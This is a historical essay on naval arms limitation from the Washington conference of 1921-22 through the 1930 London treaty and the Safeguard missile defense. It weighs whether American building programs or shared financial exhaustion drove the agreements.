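The American choice of ships changed before the powers signed the treaty. Hughes's statement of 15 December described the Colorado and the Washington as about 90 percent complete, but the Washington was only 75.9 percent complete when work stopped in February. The treaty text reproduced by ibiblio referred to the two ships to be finished only as "two ships of the West Virginia class now under construction." According to Navy General Board, the West Virginia replaced the Washington because Hughes suggested finishing the ship on which the Navy had spent the most money.

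Having already spent more on a ship was not in itself a reason to finish her, but the West Virginia was also further along, so she probably needed less additional money. The treaty's scrapping list, in Papers Past, gives the Washington's age as zero. American battleships sank the Washington as a gunnery target in November 1924.

The Washington and the Mutsu were similar in size and carried the same number of 16-inch guns. The Americans readily gave up the Washington, which was three-quarters complete, but Japan refused to give up the Mutsu, which was already in service. This fits the idea that an owner demands more for a ship as she nears completion.

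The Mutsu's completion only partly explains why she was hard to trade away. On 12 November Hughes had offered to scrap the Colorado, which was more than 80 percent complete, and he withdrew the offer only after Japan refused to give up the Mutsu. The United States could also replace the Washington with an almost identical sister, while the Mutsu's sister, the Nagato, was already in service and could not take her place. The Mutsu would probably have been easier to trade if she had been a year from completion, but Kato would still have had to explain giving up a ship that schoolchildren had helped pay for with their savings.

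## France in 1921 and cruisers from 1922 to 1930: bargaining without a program

While Hughes, Balfour and Kato argued over the Mutsu, the French delegates waited to hear how many battleships France could keep. On 5 December 1921 their ambassador, Jules Jusserand, told Hughes that France feared the three powers would settle on a principle that harmed France. Hughes replied that the three had to agree first because, unlike France, they were "in a position to continue competitive building," according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

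Before the First World War, France had the world's fourth-largest navy, ahead of Japan's. It neglected its fleet during the war to produce arms, and by 1921 Japan had passed it and Italy was catching up. Joel Blatt, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the French navy told its delegates to demand at least equality with Japan. France had no large building program to support this demand.

### Why France gave way on battleships

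On 15 December, the day the three powers settled the Mutsu dispute, Hughes offered France 175,000 tons of capital ships. The French delegates claimed the right to replace ten battleships at the new maximum size, a total of 350,000 tons. On a scale where the American limit of 525,000 tons is 5, France was asking for 3.33, more than Japan's 3, and Hughes was offering 1.67. The figure usually quoted for France, 1.75, is based on the 500,000-ton American limit in Hughes's opening plan.

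Hughes bypassed the delegates and wrote to the French premier, Aristide Briand, who had returned to Europe. In the text printed by the Taranaki Daily News, he said that the three main powers were cutting their fleets by 40 percent, and that the same cut would leave France with 102,000 tons. He called a larger share than he had offered "impossible of attainment." The Auckland Star printed the letter under a headline predicting million-ton navies if France declined. Blatt also sees a financial threat in the letter, because Hughes advised France to spend its money on reconstruction and the United States was France's main creditor.

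Briand accepted on 18 December, on condition that the ratio did not apply to smaller ships. His acceptance is weak evidence of American leverage, because the French navy had already decided that it did not need new battleships soon. In 1920 its chief of staff had found "no urgent necessity" to build them, since France was 25 percent ahead of Italy in battleships. On 26 December 1921 the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, told France's defense council that he would not spend one centime on the 175,000 tons. Briand regretted not having known this earlier, because he could have traded battleships for cruisers and submarines. In the earlier model, the limit did France so little harm (L) that it would have accepted under almost any threat.

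The contrast with Japan is also weaker evidence than it appears. Japan was building seven ships and won a limit of 315,000 tons, while France won little more than half as much. But Hughes's figure of 102,000 tons implies that he counted about 170,000 tons of existing French battleships, and Japan kept 313,300 tons after the Mutsu settlement. Each limit was therefore close to the tonnage of modern ships the country already had. France's small share shows that Hughes would not give credit for ships a country only wanted, but it does not show how much credit a building program would have earned France.

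### Why France could refuse the other limits

France was much firmer about the ships it did want. It planned to move colonial troops from North Africa across the Mediterranean in a war with Germany or Italy, and needed cruisers, destroyers and submarines to protect the route. Briand's government demanded 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines, which were 73 percent and 100 percent of the American limits in Hughes's opening plan.

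On 22 December Hughes asked whom the French submarines were meant to fight. Albert Sarraut, who now led the French delegation, replied by asking whom the Americans and British meant to fight with 525,000 tons of battleships each. In Paris, the finance minister, Paul Doumer, doubted that the navy would build so many smaller ships, and Briand worried that if the conference broke up, Britain and the United States would press France over its war debts. They decided to hold firm anyway. The British, who wanted to abolish submarines, then refused to limit cruisers and other light vessels, and the conference abandoned total tonnage limits for all these types.

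France could refuse partly because American building posed little threat to it. French planners were mainly preparing to fight Italy or Germany, so a larger American battle fleet would have done them little direct harm, and the United States had too few modern cruisers under construction to threaten a race in light ships. The three main powers also wanted their battleship agreement too much to abandon it over submarines. In his letter to Briand, reprinted in Papers Past, Hughes had admitted that France's attitude would decide whether the naval agreement succeeded. Because the others wanted its signature, France had some bargaining power without a building program.

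Blatt concludes that France lost little at Washington except prestige. Briand's government collapsed in January 1922, partly because French nationalists resented the low battleship ratio and parity with Italy that he had conceded, rather than anything he had refused. From 1924 to 1930 French naval laws provided for an average of about 33,500 tons of new ships a year.

Blatt suggests that the British and Americans might have got further by jointly offering to renew their 1919 promise to guarantee France against a German attack, which had lapsed. Such an offer would have given France a hard choice. Lloyd George discussed a guarantee with Briand that winter but offered relatively little.

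### The growth of the cruiser fleets

A cruiser was a fast warship, smaller than a battleship, that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Navies soon treated the Washington treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns as the standard for new large cruisers. Britain and Japan built many more cruisers than the United States did.

The first row of the table comes from Coolidge's *Address at the Observance of the Tenth Anniversary of the Armistice* (1928). The British figure is his total for Britain minus the ships built or authorized after the Washington conference. His speech did not cover Japan.

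| Cruisers | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by 1922 and still counted in 1928 | 32, of which 22 nearly obsolete | 48 | Not counted |
| New ships built or building, 1922–27 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Ships with 8-inch guns allowed in 1930 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Tonnage with 8-inch guns allowed in 1930 | 180,000 | 147,000 | 108,400 |
| Tonnage with smaller guns allowed in 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |

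Cruiser totals depended on which ships were included. In early 1927 Senator Frank Willis of Ohio counted 54 British cruisers and 15 American, built or building, and said he was not alarmed. Coolidge predicted 68 British cruisers and 40 American once both countries had carried out their existing legislation. The Spectator (1928) answered that Coolidge's British total included small ships that were never meant for the deep sea. It expected 26 large British cruisers and 33 large American, and the American figure apparently included 15 ships Congress had not yet approved.

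### The American position before Geneva

In December 1924 Congress authorized eight cruisers, and by late 1926 the Navy had taken steps to build five. Coolidge wanted to put off the other three. According to TIME, he proposed the delay as a way to bring the naval powers to a new agreement. In effect, he hoped to win limits through restraint, as Lloyd George had hoped to in 1919.

Some members of Congress argued that the United States could negotiate only from strength, and in March 1927 Congress overruled Coolidge and funded the three ships. It took no action on a separate Navy request for ten more. The General Board also wanted a strong construction program in place as a bargaining chip. But when the conference met at Geneva in June, the American program consisted of eight cruisers, and the yards had not begun most of them.

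### Why the Geneva conference failed

France and Italy declined to attend, so only the United States, Britain and Japan took part. Hugh Gibson, the diplomat who led the American delegation, presented detailed limits on the first day, much as Hughes had done in 1921. William Bridgeman, the head of the British Admiralty, and Admiral Saito Makoto of Japan immediately presented their own plans.

The Americans and British disagreed about both the size of the cruiser fleets and their guns.

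| | American position | British position |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage for each country | 250,000–300,000, later up to 400,000 | 425,000–600,000, by Coolidge's estimate |
| Ships of 10,000 tons | Up to 25 | 15, with 55 smaller cruisers |
| Guns | Up to 8 inches on any cruiser | 8 inches on a limited number, 6 inches on the rest |

The United States had few bases abroad, so its navy wanted large ships that could cross an ocean and fight alone. It also had few merchant ships that could carry 5- or 6-inch guns in wartime, while Britain had many. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to guard, so it wanted many small cruisers, and every 8-inch ship in a rival navy made those cruisers less useful. The British would accept equality in cruisers, but only with separate limits for ships with 8-inch and 6-inch guns. The Americans wanted one total that each navy could divide between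 the two types as it liked.

Both sides made small concessions. Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, offered to stop building 10,000-ton cruisers if smaller ones could still carry 8-inch guns. Experts thought such a ship could displace 8,300 tons. The British lowered their totals after the Japanese objected to any limits much above existing fleets. Finally, the Japanese suggested twelve 8-inch cruisers each for the United States and Britain and eight for Japan, but neither side could accept the plan, and the conference ended on 4 August.

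Gibson's opening had less effect than Hughes's, partly because Gibson had almost nothing to give up. He asked Britain to cap its existing fleet at a level that would let the United States build seventeen more large cruisers than Congress had authorized. This fits the view that a state without a building program has little leverage.

But a larger American program might not have rescued the talks, because the two navies also disagreed about the type of ship. The Americans would have been threatening to build more of the 8-inch cruisers that Britain wanted to restrict. The Spectator insisted that the British plan would have made future cruisers weaker and saved a great deal of money. The American threat could have made failure worse for Britain without making 6-inch cruisers any more useful to the United States.

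### The cruiser act of February 1929

After Geneva, in December 1927, the Coolidge administration proposed a bill to build 71 ships over five years. Its cost alarmed Congress, and the House naval committee replaced it with a bill for fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The House passed that version in March 1928, but it stalled in the Senate while diplomats were negotiating the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a treaty renouncing war.

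That summer Britain and France agreed on a proposal to limit 8-inch cruisers and larger submarines, but not 6-inch cruisers or small submarines. The General Board called it "totally unacceptable," and anger over the proposal helped revive the bill. The Senate passed the bill on 5 February 1929 by 68 votes to 12.

The U.S. Congress's *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) provided for one aircraft carrier and 15 cruisers, five in each of three fiscal years. Each cruiser could cost up to $17 million and the carrier up to $19 million, for a maximum total of $274 million. The act also asked the president to encourage a new agreement on naval limits and authorized him to suspend construction of any of the ships if the United States signed one.

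This clause made the ships easy to trade, but it does not prove that Congress ordered them for that purpose. At the House hearings, Navy witnesses said the country needed a large program whether or not Geneva had failed. Senator Simeon Fess said he had opposed new ships in 1927 but changed his mind because of the conference. He could have concluded either that the United States needed leverage or that it could no longer rely on a treaty for its security.

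Coolidge justified the cruisers as a military need. In December 1926 he said that the country should have an adequate fleet "rather irrespective of what some other country may be doing," according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926*. In 1928 he called the building bill a plan to follow as funds became available. He opposed the three-year deadline, and Papers Past's *Coolidge Disregards Desire Of Congress* reports that he then requested only £2,474,000 to start the first five cruisers and the carrier. That was about $12 million, or 12 percent of what the six ships could cost. He would probably have requested more if he had wanted to frighten Britain.

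His successor, Herbert Hoover, went further and in July 1929 delayed three of the first five cruisers while he negotiated with Britain. TIME's *Curtailment & Limitation* describes the legal dispute that followed. The act let him suspend ships after an agreement, but he did not have one yet, so the White House relied on a different clause that allowed construction to slip into the next fiscal year. When the American Legion complained, Hoover answered that agreeing on equality was better than pursuing it through "rival construction programmes," according to Papers Past's *Naval Reduction*.

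The United States lost little leverage from Hoover's delay, because he could still order the ships if the talks failed. But neither president publicly presented the program as a threat, and British ministers had to judge for themselves what the Americans would build.

### From Geneva to the London treaty

Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June 1929, leading a Labour government. On 24 July he told the House of Commons that naval plans should take account of the Kellogg-Briand Pact (Hansard 1929). He suspended part of the British building program and accepted the principle of equality with the United States. Hoover announced the delay of the three American cruisers the same day. Each government had made a concession it could reverse, much like the cooperative cuts that Downs and Rocke simulated.

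The London conference opened in January 1930 and produced a treaty in April. It adopted the British idea of separate limits for 8-inch and 6-inch cruisers, but the total tonnage was closer to the American proposal at Geneva. Britain received about 339,000 tons and the United States 323,500, with the option of matching the British fleet ship for ship. Hoover said the British cruiser fleet would be about 20 ships smaller than the figure discussed earlier. The United States could have eighteen 8-inch cruisers, seven fewer than it had wanted at Geneva and five fewer than Congress had authorized by 1929.

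Japan received 60 percent of the American tonnage in 8-inch cruisers and 70 percent in the lighter type. Its overall share was about 65 percent, higher than its battleship ratio. This fits the idea that actual construction improves a state's terms, since Japan had built more new cruisers than either rival between 1922 and 1927. France and Italy did not join the cruiser limits, so the other three powers added a clause that let them exceed their limits if building by a country outside the agreement threatened them.

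### Rival explanations of the London agreement

The American cruiser act gave Britain a reason to settle. The United States had eight large cruisers to bargain with at Geneva, and 23 by 1929. If Congress and the president carried out the whole program, Britain would fall behind in the most powerful type of cruiser unless it spent money it wanted to save. The program also allowed the Americans to make a concession, although the five cruisers they gave up had not been built.

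The British response before MacDonald took office weakens this explanation. The House had passed the fifteen-cruiser bill in March 1928, and the British press was soon counting the ships. Yet the Conservative government's main initiative that summer was a proposal with France to restrict the American type of cruiser and leave the British type free. MacDonald faced a firmer version of the same program and accepted far fewer British cruisers than Bridgeman had demanded. The change of government therefore explains the British cut better than the act does, though the Conservatives might have conceded more once the bill became law.

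Some of the improvement came before the British election. At a League of Nations disarmament meeting in the spring of 1929, the American delegates proposed new principles for comparing navies and called for reductions instead of limits. Hoover said in *Statement on Progress Toward Naval Reduction at the Geneva Meeting* that all the principal naval powers supported these principles. This suggests that Hoover taking office in March also mattered, but agreeing to general principles was much easier than agreeing on a number of cruisers.

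Another explanation is that politicians took over from naval officers. At Geneva, Jones had almost as much authority as Gibson. MacDonald complained in November 1927 that the officers there had used the methods of war to make peace. At London, he and the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, led their delegations, and the American delegation included two senators. By the end, the Americans were arguing over whether to have 30,000 more tons of cruisers with 8-inch guns or 38,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Hoover said that his naval advisers were "sharply divided," which let civilians choose between two professional opinions.

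The officers were not the only obstacle in 1927. Jones himself had offered to give up 10,000-ton ships, and Coolidge's civilian officials suggested no better compromise. Fanning (1994) argues in *Peace and Disarmament* that the Geneva talks helped prepare the London agreement even though they failed. For example, the delegates at Geneva provisionally agreed to limit large destroyers to 1,850 tons, and the London treaty used the same figure. Admirals did not lead the London talks partly because the governments had changed, and Hoover and MacDonald chose who would negotiate.

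A shortage of money had less to do with the timing. Both governments had suspended ships three months before the Wall Street crash of October 1929 made savings more attractive. Hoover estimated that matching a larger British fleet would cost between $1.4 billion and $1.75 billion, so the United States wanted to avoid a race even before the Depression had fully set in.

The cruiser act, the two new governments and the new negotiators all date from between February and July 1929, so timing alone is not enough to separate their effects. British cabinet papers showing how many American cruisers MacDonald expected would be better evidence, for the same reason that private expectations matter in the Washington case. France is a clearer example of bargaining without a program, but its navy did not want the battleships it gave up. Neither case shows what happens when a state without a program has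 to give up ships it badly wants.

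## Historians on American leverage and shared financial exhaustion

Historians agree on most of what happened at Washington but not on why Britain and Japan settled. Ernest May traces the debate in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. Harold and Margaret Sprout wrote the first serious history of the conference, *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940). They argued that the conference had prevented a new arms race, which is true only if the three governments would otherwise have kept building. They also thought it had encouraged false hopes, which the democracies were slow to give up in the 1930s.

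In the 1970s, Thomas Buckley and Roger Dingman put more weight on domestic politics. Political scientists drew on their work during the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s and 1980s. May lists Robert Kaufman's 1990 study of American naval limitation among the books that used the Washington conference to warn against signing agreements without lasting public support.

### The claim that the treaty was irrelevant

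Bruce Berkowitz made the strongest claim for mutual exhaustion in *Calculated Risks* (1987), arguing that domestic politics would have stopped the building with or without a treaty. The strategist Colin Gray reached a similar conclusion from a general theory in *House of Cards* (1992). According to the book's description on LibraryCat, Gray argued that the more states want to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting arms, so agreements are "either impossible or unimportant."

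The Washington case does not fit Gray's theory well. The American and Japanese navies were planning for war with each other in 1921, and their countries went to war twenty years later, yet they limited their battleships in between. Gray could answer that neither government wanted war in the 1920s and that the limits collapsed once Japan's ambitions grew. But if every lasting agreement counts as one that nobody needed, no successful treaty could disprove the theory.

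Berkowitz's argument is easier to test, but it conflicts with another of his claims. He compared the treaty to price controls, which hold prices down without removing the causes of inflation, and said the treaty pushed the naval race into other types of weapons. If so, governments still had money and wanted to compete, and the treaty was restraining them.

The two claims can both be true if governments could afford cruisers but not battleships. A large American cruiser of 1929 could cost up to $17 million, or about £3.5 million, while Admiral Richmond expected a new British battleship to cost £8 million, so a country might well have built several cruisers and no battleships. But Berkowitz would then have to show that governments could not afford even a few battleships, and in 1921 all three were paying for some or had agreed to do so.

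Winston Churchill took a view close to Berkowitz's in 1927, when he was Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Geneva talks were failing. According to Dingman's 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he argued that reason and each country's economic circumstances were the real limits on navies. But Churchill was talking about cruisers, when the Washington treaty already limited battleships. His opinions on naval spending also changed with events. In August 1919 he told the cabinet that Britain could stop building all major warships, but 18 months later he wanted four new capital ships a year.

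An article from the International Churchill Society (2012) calls the Britain of those years a "frugal superpower" that could hardly afford an arms race in Asia. It describes slow growth, high unemployment, heavy debt and an overvalued currency, and says that political leaders preferred military risks to economic ones. The article is good evidence of how British governments thought later in the decade, when Churchill was cutting taxes, but weaker evidence for 1921, when a cabinet facing a deeper slump authorized four battlecruisers.

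### Domestic politics as the motive

In his U.S. Naval Institute article, Dingman says that the war and new doubts about battleships made statesmen willing to consider limits, but that "the pursuit of domestic political advantage" led them to send negotiators. This explanation does not require any government to have run out of money. His best example is Harding, who had won a huge majority but whom many considered a lightweight. After Congress forced the conference on him, Harding wanted to reassert his leadership. He told his navy secretary that the American plan had to be "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country that he was sincere.

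This explains the timing of the conference and the size of the American offer better than it explains the British and Japanese replies. Lloyd George and Takahashi could also gain at home by cutting naval spending, but they could have done that without accepting a fixed ratio to the American fleet.

The same article shows that financial exhaustion was partly a matter of economic belief. In the 1920s, economists and politicians thought governments could restore prosperity by spending less, especially on weapons. By the mid-1930s, many had concluded that deficit spending could revive an economy, even if the money went on warships, and Japan was among the first countries to act on this. The slump of 1921 therefore limited naval building partly because governments believed they had to respond by cutting spending.

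American motives may also have been commercial. According to a graduate paper on the history website Global Maritime History, Robert Van Meter argued in a 1977 article that the Americans expected disarmament to help stabilize Europe and so increase demand for American exports. If he is right, the United States could have wanted an agreement even if it could afford to finish every ship.

Lloyd George had a further reason to avoid building battleships. According to John Maurer's centenary essay for The National Interest, the prime minister thought the age of the capital ship was over and distrusted the naval experts who disagreed. A government that doubts a weapon's value will give it up easily, but also has less to fear from a rival that builds it. If the whole cabinet had shared Lloyd George's view, the American program would have given Hughes little leverage over Britain. The cabinet's decision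 to order four battlecruisers suggests that it did not share this view.

### The evidence for leverage

Costlow (2022), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and former Pentagon official, argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that both American leverage and financial exhaustion mattered. His first lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. He cites Britain's ten-year planning rule of 1919 and Congress's wish to balance the budget and satisfy peace groups. For Japan, he quotes Kato Tomosaburo, who said after learning of the American invitation that there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he had an opportunity.

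Costlow argues that American shipbuilding capacity helped drive Britain and Japan to negotiate. In his view, states seek limits when they expect to lose an arms race and be left permanently weaker, and fear of a race they might win is not enough to make them do so.

The two lessons are compatible if governments knew they wanted to stop building but had not decided what they would accept in return. Kato's remark fits this reading. He had privately given up on completing the eight-eight program, but he waited for a chance to scrap it instead of cancelling it outright. He kept the yards at work, so he still had ships to trade when the conference opened.

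The best evidence of American leverage in Costlow's article is a message from senior naval officials in Tokyo. During the conference, Kato asked them whether Japan should give up its demand for 70 percent of American tonnage. The officials replied that the navy considered 70 percent absolutely necessary but thought it equally necessary for the conference to succeed. They expected a fiercer building race if the talks broke down, and said "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." They therefore accepted a lower figure.

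In this private message, people who wanted more ships gave fear of American building as the reason for the concession. That makes it much stronger evidence than a public speech about the burden of armaments. It does not show how much of their fear came from the fifteen unfinished ships and how much from American industry in general. Kato himself stressed overall strength, telling colleagues that because Japan was so much weaker than the United States and Britain, a fixed ratio would help by keeping both powers "tied down."

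On the British side, Admiral Beatty made a comparable statement to the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1920, which Maurer quotes in Goldstein and Maurer. Beatty said that even a Harding administration with "the best motives in the world" could hardly be expected to leave unfinished the ships already laid down. In terms of the earlier model, he was treating the American program as highly credible because the yards had started work. The remark also served his case for new British ships, but it shows that the unfinished American hulls strengthened that case.

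### Maurer's case that the outcome was open

Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer is the fullest reply to Berkowitz. He accepts that by the summer of 1921 all three governments wanted relief from expensive building programs and that some limit was likely. But he argues that this did not make the actual treaty likely.

Lloyd George had tried and failed twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the Americans, and he seems to have expected the Washington talks to fail too. His ambassador, Auckland Geddes, advised that his attending even the first few days might decide the result, and Churchill urged him to go, but Lloyd George stayed in London. His secretary and mistress, Frances Stevenson, wrote in her diary that he "loathes the idea" of attending. Maurer reasons that such an ambitious politician would have gone to take the credit if he had expected success, though he grants that the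 negotiations over Ireland also kept Lloyd George at home.

The naval leaders who expected an agreement thought it would let them build more ships. The British government was resigned to building eight to twelve new capital ships, and its delegation expected a treaty that allowed new construction. The American General Board wanted to finish all sixteen ships of its program, and the Japanese navy had considered terms that would let it finish twelve or fourteen.

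Maurer concludes that a "managed build-up" was much more likely than deep cuts. He compares it with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces but still deployed many new weapons. In his view, the powers scrapped their new ships instead because Hughes proposed an immediate stop to building. The conference could still have broken down over the Japanese ratio, the Mutsu, Britain's wish for new battleships or French demands. Maurer also cites the failure at Geneva in 1927 as evidence that the same governments did not reach naval agreements easily.

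Berkowitz adds that the treaty reversed the usual pattern of arms control, in which states scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones. At Washington they kept many older battleships and gave up nearly all the newest designs, to the dismay of admirals who wanted ships that used the lessons of the war.

### What Maurer's argument leaves unsettled

Maurer shows convincingly that the powers could have signed a different treaty or none. Berkowitz claimed that building would have stopped even without an agreement, and Maurer's argument only partly answers him. Lloyd George could have expected the conference to fail and still doubted that Congress would finish its ships. The better evidence against Berkowitz is that all three governments committed money to new capital ships between March and July 1921.

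Maurer's argument for a managed build-up also relies mostly on the expectations of naval officers, who had professional reasons to assume that building would continue. Many politicians, including Borah's supporters in Congress and Takahashi, wanted deeper cuts. If Maurer had given their views more weight, a large reduction would have looked less surprising.

The openness of the terms also does not prove that American ships produced them. If leverage alone had decided the result, the United States should have kept more of its program, because British and Japanese leaders expected it to finish the ships and were preparing to accept that. Hughes gave up ships anyway, probably because Harding needed a drastic offer to satisfy voters and Congress might never have funded most of the ships. American weakness at home therefore helps explain why the cuts were so deep.

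### What the powers might have built without a treaty

Maurer reports in Goldstein and Maurer that the Admiralty gave the British delegation a forecast of the three fleets if the naval race continued. By 1928, it expected the United States to have 24 modern capital ships, Japan to have completed all sixteen ships of the eight-eight program, and Britain to have 13 ships designed after Jutland. The British figure matches the Hood plus twelve new ships.

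The American figure is harder to explain because the 1916 program contained only sixteen capital ships. The Admiralty must have counted some earlier ships as modern, assumed that Congress would order more, or both.

The table compares this forecast with three other outcomes. In the "tight budgets" column, the United States finishes only its three most advanced battleships, Japan finishes only the Kaga and the Tosa, which Maurer says were due in 1922, and Britain drops the G3s. The "managed build-up" column is based on what each navy expected or was ready to accept. All the columns include new ships already in service, and the Hood counts as post-Jutland.

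| Country | Treaty | Tight budgets, no treaty | Managed build-up | Admiralty forecast for 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Britain | 3 | 1 | 9–13 | 13 |
| Japan | 2 | 4 | 12–14 | 16 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 37–43 | 53 |

The totals partly support Berkowitz. If money had been as short as he believed, the three navies would have ended up with nine new capital ships without the treaty, only one more than they had under it. Even on his assumption, though, the treaty greatly changed the balance between the fleets. Without it, Japan would have had four of the new ships, as many as the United States, and two of them would have been larger than any of the American ships. Britain would have had only the Hood.

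This also makes Japan's acceptance hard to explain by exhaustion alone. If the Japanese government had been confident that Congress would stop paying, it could have finished two more ships and matched the Americans in modern battleships. Kato instead accepted two ships against three. He may have thought the Americans might build many more, or doubted that Japan could pay for even the Kaga and the Tosa. The message from Tokyo supports the first explanation.

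If the Admiralty's forecast was right, Britain had the most to gain from the treaty. Without it, Britain would have had 54 percent as many modern ships as the United States after building twelve, at a cost of about £96 million by Richmond's estimate. Under the treaty, it had as many as the United States after building two. Japan would have had 67 percent of the American number without the treaty, the same share as it had under the treaty, so it avoided the cost of fourteen ships without lowering that share.

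Without a treaty, the result would probably have fallen between the tight-budget and Admiralty columns. All three powers had agreed to pay for another year of work, but none had secured the money to complete its program. The budgets also depended on one another, since a few more Japanese or British ships could have persuaded Congress to fund American ships it would otherwise have abandoned.

Even a partial race would have been large by prewar standards. The naval writer Hector Bywater, whom Maurer quotes, called the Anglo-German race before 1914 "a mere bagatelle" next to the programs of 1921. Maurer thinks the cruiser race of the 1920s was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been.

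### Barnett's case for refusing

Corelli Barnett, a British historian, thought Britain should have gone without a treaty, renewed its alliance with Japan as a counterweight to the United States, and built more ships. In *The Collapse of British Power* (1972), he called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history." According to the Global Maritime History paper, he complained that naive diplomats gave up British superiority against the advice of their admirals. He objected especially to the ten-year building holiday and thought Britain needed larger forces to defend the empire once it had lost Japan as an ally.

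The Admiralty's forecast supports Barnett's argument more than his critics might expect. It put Britain and Japan together at 29 modern capital ships in 1928, against 24 for the United States. Barnett was also right that the building holiday threatened British armor and gun factories.

Maurer questions in reply whether twelve new ships and a Japanese alliance would have made Britain safer. He argues that the treaty spared Britain the expense of the ships and prevented what he calls an "incipient cold war" with the United States. The two countries could then share control of the seas as equals. He thinks war between them was unlikely anyway, because both had open political systems, but he does not blame the statesmen of 1921 for fearing one so soon after the war with Germany.

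Barnett's plan also depended on Japan's willingness to fight the United States on Britain's behalf. Without it, Britain could not have counted on a combined fleet larger than the American one. A renewed alliance might have restrained Japan in the 1930s, as Curzon had hoped in 1921, or it might have tied Britain to a country bent on expansion in China. Canada's opposition would have made it difficult to renew the alliance in any form that threatened the United States.

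Historians also disagree about how much the treaty weakened Britain. According to the same paper, Stephen Roskill, a former official historian of the Royal Navy, thought it reduced British sea power in the 1920s. John Ferris argued in 1997 that it reduced the Royal Navy no faster than foreign building would have anyway. Ferris's comparison is more useful for judging the decision to sign, because without the treaty Britain would still have lost the naval lead it had in 1919, and would have had to pay for new ships just to slow that decline.

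### How poverty and the building programs worked together

The foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, combined the two main explanations in a telegram to Balfour during the conference. According to the Global Maritime History paper, Curzon feared that if the talks failed, Britain would have to join an arms race that it could not afford and lacked the political will to sustain. Britain feared a race because it was short of money, but it faced one only because other countries were building ships.

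Maurer's emphasis has shifted the same way. In 1993 he mainly stressed diplomacy and chance. In his centenary essay for The National Interest, he writes that the United States "held the whip hand" because it had the strongest economy and a naval program that others wanted to limit. He also gives more attention to the slump. Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921, after its naval budget had grown more than fivefold in six years. Kato complained that the country's wealth had not kept pace and that he was at his "wit's end."

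The essay also describes a financial source of American leverage. Japan's balance of payments was worsening, and its government hoped for loans from Wall Street. Britain had its war debt to settle. Both therefore had reason to please the Americans even if the United States never finished another battleship. This makes it harder to credit the 1916 program with all of their concessions. Capistrano also treats the end of Britain's alliance with Japan as part of the same settlement, so Britain was bargaining with more than ships.

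The unfinished American ships explain Britain's terms better than Japan's. Hughes gave credit for partly built ships, which made equality with Britain a plausible demand but barely changed Japan's share.

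## Cold War weapons built or funded as bargaining chips

During the Cold War, American officials openly told Congress that they needed money for certain weapons to use as bargaining chips, and their declassified papers often show what they thought in private. The United States gave up almost all of the Safeguard missile defense, kept the long-range cruise missile, and deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe before agreeing to destroy them.

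### Safeguard and the treaty of 1972

Safeguard was a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors for shooting down ballistic missiles. President Richard Nixon announced it in March 1969 with plans for twelve sites. According to Burr's (2001) collection of declassified documents, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, its official purposes were to stop an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack and to protect some American missile silos.

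Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also saw the missile defense system as a bargaining chip. The Soviets were quickly adding intercontinental missiles and worried about American defenses, so Nixon and Kissinger hoped to trade limits on American defenses for limits on Soviet missiles. According to handwritten notes on Kissinger's *Modified Sentinel System* (1969), a March memorandum to the president, the Soviets had closed the gap, were still building and wanted to talk.

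Critics doubted that a system as complicated as Safeguard would work. They also feared that the Soviets would add warheads to overwhelm it, according to the National Security Archive. In August 1969 the Senate came within a vote of stopping it. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* describes how Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, first proposed banning even research on Safeguard and lost by 89 votes to 11. Other opponents then persuaded her to allow research on different systems, and the vote on that version was a tie, as Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1969) records. A tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it.

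| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1969 | End Safeguard but allow research on other systems | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but no deployment | 49 | 51 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cut funds for the two existing sites | 33 | 62 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cut $322.2 million for additional sites | 47 | 52 |
| About 19 August 1970 | Block the third and fourth sites without cutting total funds | 45 | 53 |

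The second result comes from Voteview, the third from Voteview's record of the following year, the fourth from Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483* (1970), and the last from NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon Wins*. Senators were much more willing to refuse new sites than to abandon those under construction. Congress had treated battleships the same way after 1918.

By 1970 the administration was telling senators that it needed the additional sites for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969. A State Department paper from January 1970 made a similar but more careful case in private. It said that postponing the additional sites would do little harm if work on the first ones continued, but that if Congress rejected the additional sites outright, the Soviets might lose nearly all their incentive to limit missile defenses.

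The Soviets weakened this argument before the Senate voted on expansion. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to let each country defend only its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. Instead, the Soviet delegation showed interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that if this leaked, Congress would see even less reason to pay for Safeguard. The Soviets firmly repeated their position in August, the month of the votes.

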